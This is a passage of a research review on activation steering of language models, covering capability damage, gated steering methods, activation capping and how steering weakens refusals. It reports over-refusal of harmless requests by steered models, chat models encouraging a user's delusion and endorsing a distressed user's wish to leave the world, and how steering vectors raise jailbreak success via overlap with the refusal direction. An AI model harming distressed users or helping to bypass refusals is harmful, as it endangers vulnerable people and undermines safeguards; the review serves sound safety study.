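A trade-off curve shows how much a method damages a model's other abilities at each level of toxicity. Researchers draw one by running the method at several strengths and plotting damage against toxicity. One method is better than another where it does less damage at the same toxicity.

Comparing perplexity at a single steering strength can be misleading if the methods reduce toxicity by different amounts. At the chosen strength, steering and DPO leave Llama with almost the same perplexity, about 15, but DPO lowers toxicity to 0.241 and steering only to 0.335. Getting near DPO's toxicity level takes the higher steering strength, which raises perplexity to 34. In all four models, DPO has both lower toxicity and lower perplexity than the stronger steering. DPO clearly beats this steering method, but not steering in general, since Yang and colleagues'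 neuron editing competed much better with DPO.

Raj instead limited the permitted damage and looked for the largest effect within that limit. He steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery but not toxicity. For each behaviour he chose a layer, then the strength that had the largest effect while lowering accuracy by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The limit applied separately to MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, one of science questions and one of everyday common sense. To be cautious, he required even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each test to stay within the limit.

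He then tested the same settings, unchanged, on new questions. The behavioural effects held up very well, but the damage often exceeded the limits. Only 37.5% of the settings chosen under the 1-point limit still had a reliable effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% for the 3-point limit and 76.8% for the 5-point limit.

Some of the failures at 1 point probably occurred because the tests had too few questions. If steering changed whether the model was right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with equal gains and losses, the lower end of the interval would still be about 1.1 points below zero, so a harmless setting would fail. The 3-point result is more worrying, because more than a quarter of the settings failed even though Raj had selected them for passing the same kind of test. When a paper reports damage on the same questions used to choose the steering strength, steering will tend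 to look safer than it is.

Raj also compared the steering vectors with random vectors of the same length and with vectors built from shuffled labels. The steering vectors changed the intended behaviour much more, so the intended effect depends on the vector's direction, even if much of the damage would come from adding almost any vector of the same length.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the widest comparison of trade-offs, SteerScope, which tested 23 methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. As in AxBench, each method had to work a given concept into the model's answers. The researchers ran the adjustable methods at several strengths and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusal, among other things. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No activation-steering method, including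 those based on sparse autoencoders, expressed the concept better than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage.

This agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' finding two years earlier that a safety prompt lowered accuracy far less than steering did. Other kinds of steering may lower it less than theirs did. In SteerScope, methods that learn the intervention from examples of good output tended to have better trade-offs than those that compute it from averages. LinEAS, for example, hardly lowered MMLU scores in detoxification, though it had an easier task and was given fewer tests for damage.

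### Damage that the usual tests miss

Perplexity on Wikipedia is a weak test of reasoning. It averages over all tokens, most of which matter little to the argument in ordinary prose. If steering made one token in every hundred a hundred times less likely and left the rest alone, perplexity would rise by only about 5%, but in a mathematics problem that one token could be the answer. The test also gives the model the real preceding text at every step, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

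Multiple-choice tests can likewise miss damage that builds up over a long answer. Suppose steering gives each token a 0.5% chance of going wrong. A one-letter answer would be free of errors 99.5% of the time, but a 300-token answer only 22% of the time. Real errors won't be independent or equally serious, but a longer answer has more chances to go wrong.

Harabor and colleagues reported this problem in a study of 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had published for detecting hidden triggers, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

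The random directions are the most useful part of this design for work on toxicity. Steering that damages a model overall can also reduce its toxic output, and a test that measures only toxicity would count that as success. If random vectors of the same length reduce toxicity nearly as much as the chosen vector, the chosen vector probably doesn't isolate toxicity.

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate the damage. Phi-3 Mini's strong bias toward option C would have lowered its MMLU score even if its knowledge was intact. But its score also fell on GSM8K, which isn't multiple-choice, so the bias probably doesn't explain all of the damage.

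A test can detect damage only if its prompts bring that damage out. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) therefore used several kinds of prompt to measure how steering one behaviour changed 67 behaviours. The researchers first found how strongly they could steer each behaviour before the text degenerated, so that they wouldn't mistake gibberish for a change in character. Raj found that settings that passed his three protected tests could still harm unprotected abilities, and that effects on multiple-choice answers carried over unevenly to free writing. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues gave steered models prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect often survived, but fluency and relevance fell more than in English.

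### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning damages models too. DPO raised perplexity in all four models that Yang and colleagues tested, though only slightly in GPT-2. InstructGPT lost some ability on standard tests, and Llama 2 refused many harmless questions.

Developers can limit this damage during training, however, by penalising drift from the original model or adding ordinary text to the training data. With a steering vector computed as a difference in means, the operator can limit damage only through the choice of layer and strength, which may be why learned interventions do better.

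Fine-tuning has become much better at avoiding over-refusal. Anthropic's 2026 models refused fewer than 2% of harmless requests in the company's own tests, while O'Brien and colleagues' gentler steering setting refused 36% to 41%. The tests and models differ too much for a direct comparison, and Phi-3 Mini already refused 22% of XSTest's safe questions before steering. Still, adding constant refusal steering to a current chat model risks raising an over-refusal rate that is now very low. However, an operator can turn steering down or off at once, whereas undoing fine-tuning means going back to the old weights.

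### Does vague or broken text count as a success?

An empty answer has a toxicity score of zero, so a low score alone doesn't show that a steered model is still useful. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to harmless prompts, of which 20 are toxic and 80 are civil and useful. After steering, 5 are toxic, 40 are incoherent and 55 are civil and useful. It would be accurate to report that toxicity fell from 20% to 5%, but misleading to report only that, because the steered model also gives 25 fewer good answers, and 8% of its 60 coherent answers are toxic.

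A poor answer is easier to accept when the request is harmful. Someone who asks for help with a poisoning and gets gibberish has received no help, which is what matters most. A clear refusal is still better, because it lets a misunderstood person with innocent intentions explain, and because a model that produces gibberish on one try may produce something usable on the next. Researchers should count an incoherent answer to a harmless request as a failure.

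Vagueness is harder to catch than incoherence. A steered model asked why a particular slur is offensive might reply that some words hurt people and that kindness is important. The reply is fluent, civil and on topic. SteerScope's judge gives the top relevance score to any answer that relates clearly and directly to the instruction, so this reply might well receive it. To detect the missing information, a judge would have to compare the steered and unsteered answers, or check whether the reply contains the facts the user asked for.

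## Can a model be steered only when it is about to do harm?

Conditional steering can remove much of a model's harmful output while leaving most harmless text unchanged, at least in tests on open-weight models. Always-on steering affects every token, so it must be weak to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. Conditional steering can be stronger because it acts only where a detector finds signs of harm. But the detectors make many mistakes on kinds of text that weren't among the examples used to build them.

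### A gate on the prompt

In the earlier example, subtracting (1.5, 0) moved a toxic activation from (2.5, 4) to (1, 4), but it also moved a harmless one from (1, 4) to (−0.5, 4). Suppose a gate allows steering only when the first number, which stands for toxicity, exceeds 2. The toxic activation still moves to (1, 4), and the harmless one stays where it was. But the gate can also leave a toxic activation of (1.9, 4) unsteered, or let a harmless one of (2.1, 4), perhaps from a question about killing a Python process, be moved to (0.6, 4).

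The best-known method of this kind is CAST (conditional activation steering), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. It uses one vector, $c$, to detect harmful requests and another, $v$, to make the model refuse:

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + \alpha v & \text{if } s(x) > \theta \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection onto $c$, and $\theta$ is the threshold. If $c$ is (1, 0), the similarity is 0.53 for the activation (2.5, 4) and 0.24 for (1, 4), so a threshold of 0.4 separates them. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048.

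To build the gate, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired them with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. These are the results for three of them.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before | After | Harmless prompts refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
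| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. Operators can also build gates for single subjects and combine them, for example to refuse requests that involve hate speech or ask for a legal opinion.

However, the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless training prompts, which made the test easy. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tried CAST on mathematics problems, and all three of their models scored 0%. Without steering, the models solved 79% to 96% of GSM8K's school problems. Sheng and colleagues think the models refused the problems because the gate misclassified them as harmful requests. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, also found that CAST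 reduced GSM8K accuracy, from 74.6% to 0.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.9% to 1.1% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Both teams tested CAST as a rival to their own methods, and its gate might well have avoided these false alarms if its harmless examples had included some mathematics. XSTest would hardly have revealed the problem, because it checks for false alarms on questions that sound dangerous, and this gate was triggered by questions that sound harmless. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, Llama with CAST still answered 90.0% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 92.4% without steering.

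CAST can also check too early. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which used the official code, reports that the gate runs only while the model reads the prompt. If the request looks harmless and the harm appears only in the answer, the model gets no steering. Chua and colleagues found that a harmfulness signal can appear during the answer even when the prompt produced only a weak one, which is a good reason to keep checking as the model writes.

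### Scaling the push to the evidence

Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) checks every token, and replaces the on-off switch with a dial. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to estimate the probability $g(x)$ that an activation comes from toxic text. They then mix the original activation with the steered one in that proportion:

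$$x' = (1 - g(x))\,x + g(x)\,T(x)$$

$T$ can be any steering method. Suppose it subtracts (1.5, 0), and the classifier gives the toxic activation a 0.9 probability of being toxic and the harmless one 0.1. Scaling the subtraction by these probabilities moves the toxic activation from (2.5, 4) to (1.15, 4) and the harmless one from (1, 4) to (0.85, 4), so each moves by roughly the right amount.

The classifier learns from just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic, so the researchers train it on the average activation of each sentence, although it later judges single tokens. To compare methods fairly, they let each method raise perplexity by at most 5% and lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table gives the lowest toxicity each method reached on the difficult TET prompts within those limits, followed by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Contrastive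 activation addition and LinEAS are always on unless combined with DSAS.

| Method | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% / 13.65 | 18.5% / 14.81 | 29.4% / 10.66 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% / 14.27 | 4.5% / 15.52 | 14.2% / 11.12 |
| The same with DSAS | 8.6% / 14.16 | 3.5% / 14.78 | 9.8% / 11.02 |
| LinEAS | 9.8% / 13.95 | 6.5% / 14.78 | 15.6% / 11.04 |
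| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% / 14.32 | 2.3% / 15.48 | 12.8% / 11.09 |
| CAST | 11.5% / 14.28 | 14.1% / 14.83 | 11.1% / 11.12 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% / 14.19 | 6.9% / 15.33 | 16.3% / 11.08 |

DSAS lowered toxicity in every pairing. It also lowered perplexity when paired with contrastive activation addition, but perplexity rose slightly with LinEAS because the gate allowed stronger steering, which the researchers chose under their selection rule. CAST worked well on the larger Qwen model but removed less than a quarter of Gemma's toxicity. The researchers picked the steering strengths using the same results they report, so all the steered figures are probably a little better than they would be on new prompts.

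A demonstration with bananas in place of toxicity shows that the gate can protect text unrelated to the steered concept. With always-on steering away from bananas, the model continued the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest with text about computer code. With DSAS at twice the strength, it wrote that the old man had many children and loved them very much. But the gate didn't improve the text where steering was supposed to act. Given a sentence about a monkey that loves bananas, one combination with DSAS wrote about cheese and another produced nonsense about text files.

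Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) published a finer version, *GAPS*, in September. CAST and DSAS decide how strongly to steer a token, but then apply the whole vector. GAPS also decides which entries of the activation to change:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,g(x)\,\big(m^{\mathrm{sep}} \odot m^{\mathrm{post}}(x)\big) \odot v$$

Here $g$ is the gate from CAST or DSAS, $v$ points away from toxicity, and each entry of the two masks is 0 or 1. The mask $m^{\mathrm{sep}}$ is fixed in advance and drops entries whose values hardly differ between toxic and non-toxic texts. The mask $m^{\mathrm{post}}$ is recomputed for every token and keeps an entry only if its current value is more likely under the toxic texts than under the non-toxic ones.

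In the small example, the first number averages 3 in the toxic set and 1 in the non-toxic set. If both sets are equally spread out around their averages, a value is more likely to be toxic than non-toxic exactly when it exceeds the midpoint, 2. So the second mask reproduces the gate from the start of this section, but with a separate threshold for every entry. The first mask would leave out the second number because its average is the same in both sets.

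Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on RealToxicityPrompts with the same limits on damage, except that they replaced MMLU accuracy with the probability the model gives to the correct option. The table shows the share of toxic continuations and then perplexity.

| Method | Gemma 3, 4B | Qwen 3, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52% / 16.06 | 6.42% / 13.43 |
| CAST | 3.70% / 15.88 | 3.56% / 14.00 |
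| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% / 15.70 | 2.12% / 14.02 |
| DSAS | 3.52% / 15.76 | 4.06% / 13.80 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% / 16.54 | 2.32% / 14.07 |

The researchers also ran always-on steering at a range of strengths. At equal toxicity, it raised perplexity more than DSAS did in both models, and adding GAPS to DSAS kept perplexity as low as DSAS alone or lower. Most of the gain came from the mask that changes with every token. In Qwen, that mask alone did better than the pair, with 1.86% toxic continuations. These results are consistent with the idea that much of the damage from steering comes from moving activations that were already fine.

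Adjusting the steering strength to each input protects harmless text only if the signal that sets the strength is reliable. AdaSteer, a 2025 method, sets its strength using both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which seems to fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent the two separately. When Kwon and colleagues tested it, Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K math benchmark fell only from 74.6% to 71.8%, but Qwen's fell from 82.9% to 7.4%.

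### A map that is zero on harmless activations

AlphaSteer has no threshold and no separate classifier. It learns a matrix $\Delta$ that computes the push from the activation itself, and requires the result to be zero for harmless prompts:

$$x' = x + \lambda \Delta x, \qquad \Delta H_b = 0$$

The columns of $H_b$ are activations that Sheng and colleagues recorded on harmless prompts, and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. The constraint says that every row of $\Delta$ lies in the null space of $H_b$, the set of directions at right angles to all those activations. To enforce it, the researchers write

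$$\Delta = \tilde{\Delta} P, \qquad P H_b = 0$$

where $P$ is a projection that keeps only the part of an activation lying in the null space. They then fit $\tilde{\Delta}$ by least squares so that $\tilde{\Delta} P H_m$ comes close to the refusal vector for every harmful activation in $H_m$.

$P$ first removes the parts of an activation that harmless prompts also use. Harmful prompts leave a remainder, which $\tilde{\Delta}$ turns into a push towards refusal, while harmless prompts leave nothing and so get no push.

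Two numbers are enough to show how this works, and where it stops working. Suppose (1, 4) is the only harmless activation on record, and the aim is to move (2.5, 4) by (−1.5, 0). This matrix does both jobs:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

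But a second harmless activation, (0.5, 4), was not on record, and the matrix moves it by (0.5, 0). If the operator records it too, the two harmless activations span the whole plane, the null space contains only zero, and no steering is possible. Real activations have thousands of entries, and those from harmless prompts have only small components along many directions. AlphaSteer treats the smallest of these components as zero, so the push on harmless prompts is close to zero but not exactly zero, and even this is guaranteed only for prompts like those on record.

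The researchers tested AlphaSteer on 100 harmful questions, each rewritten with seven known types of attack, and compared it with adding the same refusal vector for every prompt.

| Model and treatment | Attacks resisted | Safe XSTest questions answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Always-on refusal vector | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
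| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Always-on refusal vector | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Always-on refusal vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

AlphaSteer combined safety and usefulness better than the other refusal methods covered here. It lost a few points of protection but restored nearly all of the model's usefulness. Its weakest result was 63%, for Llama against one type of attack.

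AlphaSteer did less well in the toxicity tests, where Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues gave it only 32 sentences of each kind. They think the size of the matrix $\Delta$ is the reason. For a model with 4,096 entries per activation, $\Delta$ has almost 17 million numbers, which is a lot to learn from so few examples. Sheng and colleagues have not tested AlphaSteer on reasoning models or on larger models.

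### Capping drift from the normal range

The methods so far look for signs of harm. Activation capping instead checks whether the model is still behaving like its usual self. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, asked models to play 275 characters, from economist to demon. The axis is the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average over the characters, so activations far along it are typical of the assistant. The cap sets a minimum:

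$$x' = x - v\,\min(v \cdot x - \tau,\ 0)$$

$v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the floor. If $\tau$ is 1 and an activation reaches only 0.4 along the axis, the formula adds $0.6v$ to bring it up to 1. If the activation reaches 1.5, the minimum is 0 and the formula leaves it unchanged.

The researchers tested the cap with prompts that tell the model to play a character willing to help with harm. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked without the character. Capping eight layers of Qwen3-32B or 16 layers of Llama-3.3-70B cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A cut of that size would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the answers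 harmful.

The cap is more interesting for conversations that go wrong gradually, without an attack. In simulated conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness, all three models in the study drifted away from the assistant's end of the axis. In one, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages with the cap on, Qwen stopped encouraging the user's delusion and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. A gate like CAST's could easily miss such problems, because no single message has to look like a harmful request. However, these examples are a handful of chosen cases with simulated users.

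The researchers set the floor of the "normal range" at the 25th percentile of all the responses they had collected, most of which were given in character. They report that the average assistant response lies at about the same point, so many ordinary answers must fall below the floor and be steered slightly.

In other languages, almost all of the model's states may fall below a floor set in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured where Qwen3-32B's default state lies in 31 languages, and only English was above that floor. In the other 30, the cap would alter the model's average state even when nothing was wrong, and the change would be largest in the languages with the least web text. The paper did not measure whether capped answers in those languages got worse. The axis also differs between languages, with cosine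 similarity to the English axis ranging from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. When the researchers steered along the axis in nine languages, the English version worked nearly as well as each language's own, with differences of about two percentage points, so recalibrating the floor seems more urgent than recalibrating the axis.

### What does the model write instead?

CAST and AlphaSteer push the model towards refusal, and refusals produced this way tend to be short. Kwon and colleagues found that steered models often gave only a stock sentence. That is safe, but it doesn't help someone who had a legitimate reason to ask or who needs to hear about a better option.

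SafeSteer, from 2025, pushes the model towards safe text on the subject of the request without aiming for a refusal. It had a fairly small effect in Kwon and colleagues' tests. Llama-3.1-8B offered a safe alternative in 31.0% of its answers to harmful requests, up from 22.4%, and still gave many stock refusals. Steering models towards the assistant along the assistant axis had a similar effect with less effort. The models mostly kept engaging with the question but gave a harmless answer. When asked in the role of an eco-extremist how to disrupt businesses, Llama-3.3-70B suggested boycotts instead of cyberattacks.

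Kwon and colleagues' own method, AltSteer (August 2026), aims for a refusal followed by a constructive alternative. It uses two vectors. One points towards refusal. The other is the difference between refusals with an explanation and a safe suggestion, and bare refusals of the same requests. Their strengths change as the answer proceeds:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(0)}\Big(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\Big), \qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\mathrm{alt}}^{(0)}\Big(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\Big)$$

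Here $i$ is the token's position and $T$ is the maximum length, 512 tokens. In Llama, the refusal strength starts at 1.5 and the alternative strength at 1.0. By token 128, the refusal strength has fallen to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5, so the model refuses first and then explains.

With AltSteer, Llama offered alternatives in 74.6% of its answers to harmful requests, up from 24.5%. But the share of alternatives that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%, so about 13% of all answers now contained an unsafe alternative, compared with 2% before. Kwon and colleagues emphasise the safe alternatives, which rose from 22.4% to 61.1% of answers, and acknowledge the unsafe ones as a limitation. An operator whose main concern is preventing harm would probably prefer the stock refusals. AltSteer did not improve Qwen2.5-7B, which already offered alternatives most of the time.

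AltSteer barely affected harmless requests. Llama answered 93.6% of XSTest's safe questions with and without it, and its GSM8K score stayed within half a point. This is because AltSteer's gate allows steering only if the activations lean towards refusal on average over all layers. But such a gate opens mainly for requests the model was already inclined to refuse, which probably explains why AltSteer didn't make Llama refuse more often. The refusal rate fell from 93.5% to 92.3% on one set of harmful requests and from 74.9% to 73.8% on another. AltSteer improves the wording of refusals but does little about the residual failures, where the model doesn't refuse at all.

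### When the gate is wrong

Any gate that decides when to steer is a classifier, even if it is built as a similarity score or a matrix. Such classifiers can be very accurate on familiar data and much less accurate on new data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven open-weight models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but they caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two other datasets.

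The researchers then examined what the classifiers had learned. They rewrote harmful requests to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests, as well as 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions. A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well on the familiar data, so the activation classifiers may have been detecting little more than alarming words and a typical way of asking.

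Those classifiers each learned from a single set of harmful requests, and broader training helps. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained classifiers for three models, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, on a mixture of 13 datasets, leaving one out each time for testing. They measured AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. Scores did not collapse on the unseen datasets. On one set of harmful requests, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B reached 81%, and 91% with a short added instruction asking the model to classify the message. The instruction worked about as well with the meaningless labels A and B as with "malicious" and "benign".

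A classifier that is good at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones can still miss many harmful ones at a usable threshold. David and Fomin cite a study by McKenzie and colleagues in which activation classifiers caught 43% of harmful cases in unfamiliar data at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, a gate with those rates would steer 43 of them, miss 57, and also steer 99 harmless requests. It would steer far fewer harmless requests than always-on steering, but more than two-thirds of the requests it steered would be harmless.

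The gate's misses matter most when they are requests that safety training also failed to cover. Suppose a model answers 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a gate catches 90% of the 1,000. If its misses were spread evenly, only 2 harmful answers would remain. If the 20 are unusual requests and the gate catches half of them, 10 remain. A test on ordinary harmful prompts can't distinguish these cases, because the model refuses most of those prompts anyway. Chua and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap depends on how the request is disguised. A gate that reads the harmfulness signal could still catch role-play prompts, but might well miss requests disguised as programming tasks.

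### Steering or blocking?

An operator with a reliable gate could stop the model and print a fixed refusal. This causes no garbled text and never fails once the gate has opened, so steering towards a flat refusal seems to add little. On Llama, for example, the refusal vector stopped all the attacks when it was always on, so the learned map must have pushed too weakly on the 8% that got past AlphaSteer. A blocker that relied on the same signal would probably have missed many of them too.

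A separate classifier can also read the finished answer, which often reveals more than the request does, and it works with any model. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, the best language model used as a monitor caught about 55% of harmful cases, against 43% for the activation classifiers. A separate model may fail on different inputs from the model it monitors. But it adds cost and delay, and it isn't always more accurate, as Zhao and colleagues' comparison with Llama Guard 3 showed.

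The case for steering is stronger where blocking would be too crude. If DSAS estimates only a 30% chance that a token is toxic, it makes a small change, and the user may not notice a false alarm. A blocker can only let the text through or stop it. A novelist or a moderator who works with abusive language would probably prefer the small change. For someone in distress, a capped model that keeps talking and suggests outside help is surely better than an error message. Even in these cases, an operator could instead pass flagged requests to another model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or have a second pass rewrite the answer. Kwon and colleagues concede that rewriting may give better answers than AltSteer when the operator can accept the extra delay.

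The main experiments on these methods compare types of steering with each other or with an unsteered model, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the gate and how much from the adjustment. Developers can also train a gate and an adjustment together as a small add-on to the model, which the section "Can the effect of steering be trained into the model?" covers.

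## Can steering weaken the safeguards it is meant to support?

Steering a chat model for a harmless purpose, such as getting it to write in a particular format, can make it comply with harmful requests more often. The effect is usually small for plainly worded requests but can be very large for requests reworded to get past refusals. It also depends on the steering vector, and some vectors make a model safer. Most of the evidence concerns vectors for behaviours other than toxicity, but one result suggests that steering away from hateful views could have the same side effect.

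### How much more often do steered models comply?

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tests vectors built with contrastive activation addition for nine behaviours, including flattery, openness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. The researchers applied the vectors to six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, both as written and with two simple, well-known kinds of attack wording.

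When requests were left as written, steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. With the attack wording, some vectors raised that share by more than 30 points. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. Steering towards flattery or openness generally made models more compliant, as one might expect. But steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them safer, so a behaviour's name is a poor guide to the side effects of steering towards it.

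The usual capability tests would not have revealed the problem. The three vectors the researchers tested on MMLU changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 1.5 points in the largest Qwen.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a developer might want. One makes a model more willing to answer harmless instructions, and the other makes it write in JSON, a standard data format. Both vectors worked. In Gemma 7B, for example, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless instructions from 18% to 1%, and the format vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

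The researchers then gave the steered models 400 plainly worded harmful requests. The compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. It could offer little benefit in return, because the unsteered model had refused only 2% of the harmless instructions. A vector meant to reduce refusals could be expected to reduce some refusals of harmful requests too. The JSON vector's effect is more surprising, because it was built from formatting instructions and had no connection to safety, yet it raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%.

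Automated attacks also succeeded more often against steered models. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 77% without steering to 95% with the compliance vector and about 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks gained 4 to 14 percentage points, but the researchers tested these on only 50 requests, so the smallest gain is two extra answers. The ICML conference version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

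The most worrying result for detoxification involves the vector representing opposition to LGBTQ rights. Adding it made models refuse more often, even when requests were harmless. Subtracting it had roughly the opposite effect, so models steered away from these views complied with harmful requests more often. Subtracting a toxicity vector is a similar intervention. None of the nine vectors represented toxicity in general, so the result doesn't prove that detoxification has this side effect, but it is a reason to test for it.

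### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain these effects by geometry. If $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then adding a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes an activation's component along it to

$$\hat{r} \cdot (x + \alpha v) = \hat{r} \cdot x + \alpha\,\lVert v \rVert \cos(v, \hat{r})$$

Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation's component along the refusal direction exceeds 3. A steering vector of length 10 that has a cosine similarity of −0.2 to that direction and is applied at a strength of 1.5 lowers the component by 3. The model still refuses a blunt request, whose component falls from 8 to 5, but it answers a disguised one, whose component falls from 5 to 2. This would explain why steering often has little effect on plain requests but makes attacks much more effective.

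The measurements fit this account well. Under one of the two attacks, the correlation between a vector's overlap with the refusal direction and its effect on harmful answers was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest Qwen model showed no such relationship under that attack, though it did in the other tests. The effect of a given overlap also seemed to grow with model size. Some of that growth may only reflect larger activations in some models, since longer vectors steer more strongly at the same nominal strength.

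A strong correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the whole effect. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the refusal component from each vector before applying it. If the overlap explained everything, the side effects should have disappeared, but they shrank by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen under one attack, the average change in harmful answers fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

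The researchers suggest two reasons. Several directions may control refusal, so removing one leaves the others, and later layers may convert the rest of the vector into something that affects refusal again. The later version of *The Rogue Scalpel* also provides evidence for a more general cause, since even random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13% (2% to 27% in the first version). In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about ±0.016 with any given direction, so overlap with a single refusal direction can hardly account for that result.

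### A shift in the first words

Xiong and colleagues propose that steering weakens refusals by changing how answers begin. Their proposal builds on Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few words. If a vector makes "I cannot" a less likely opening, the model may start to comply and then continue.

To test this, the researchers compared the predictions of steered and unsteered models token by token on 125 harmful answers that another model had written. In both models they examined, the predictions differed most for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. This could explain the JSON vector's side effect, because an answer that opens with a curly bracket can't open with an apology.

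The comparison shows where steering changes the probabilities, but it doesn't show that those early changes cause the harmful answers. A better test would be to steer only the opening tokens, then only the later ones, and compare the results.

Xiong and colleagues also found that steering moves the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot of a late layer, about 60% of the harmful requests crossed the line between the two groups. Such plots distort distances, so the 60% figure means little, but a shift of this kind would fit the geometric explanation. The two causes are compatible, because a push away from refusal inside the model should show up first in the words that open a refusal.

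### Can the side effect be removed?

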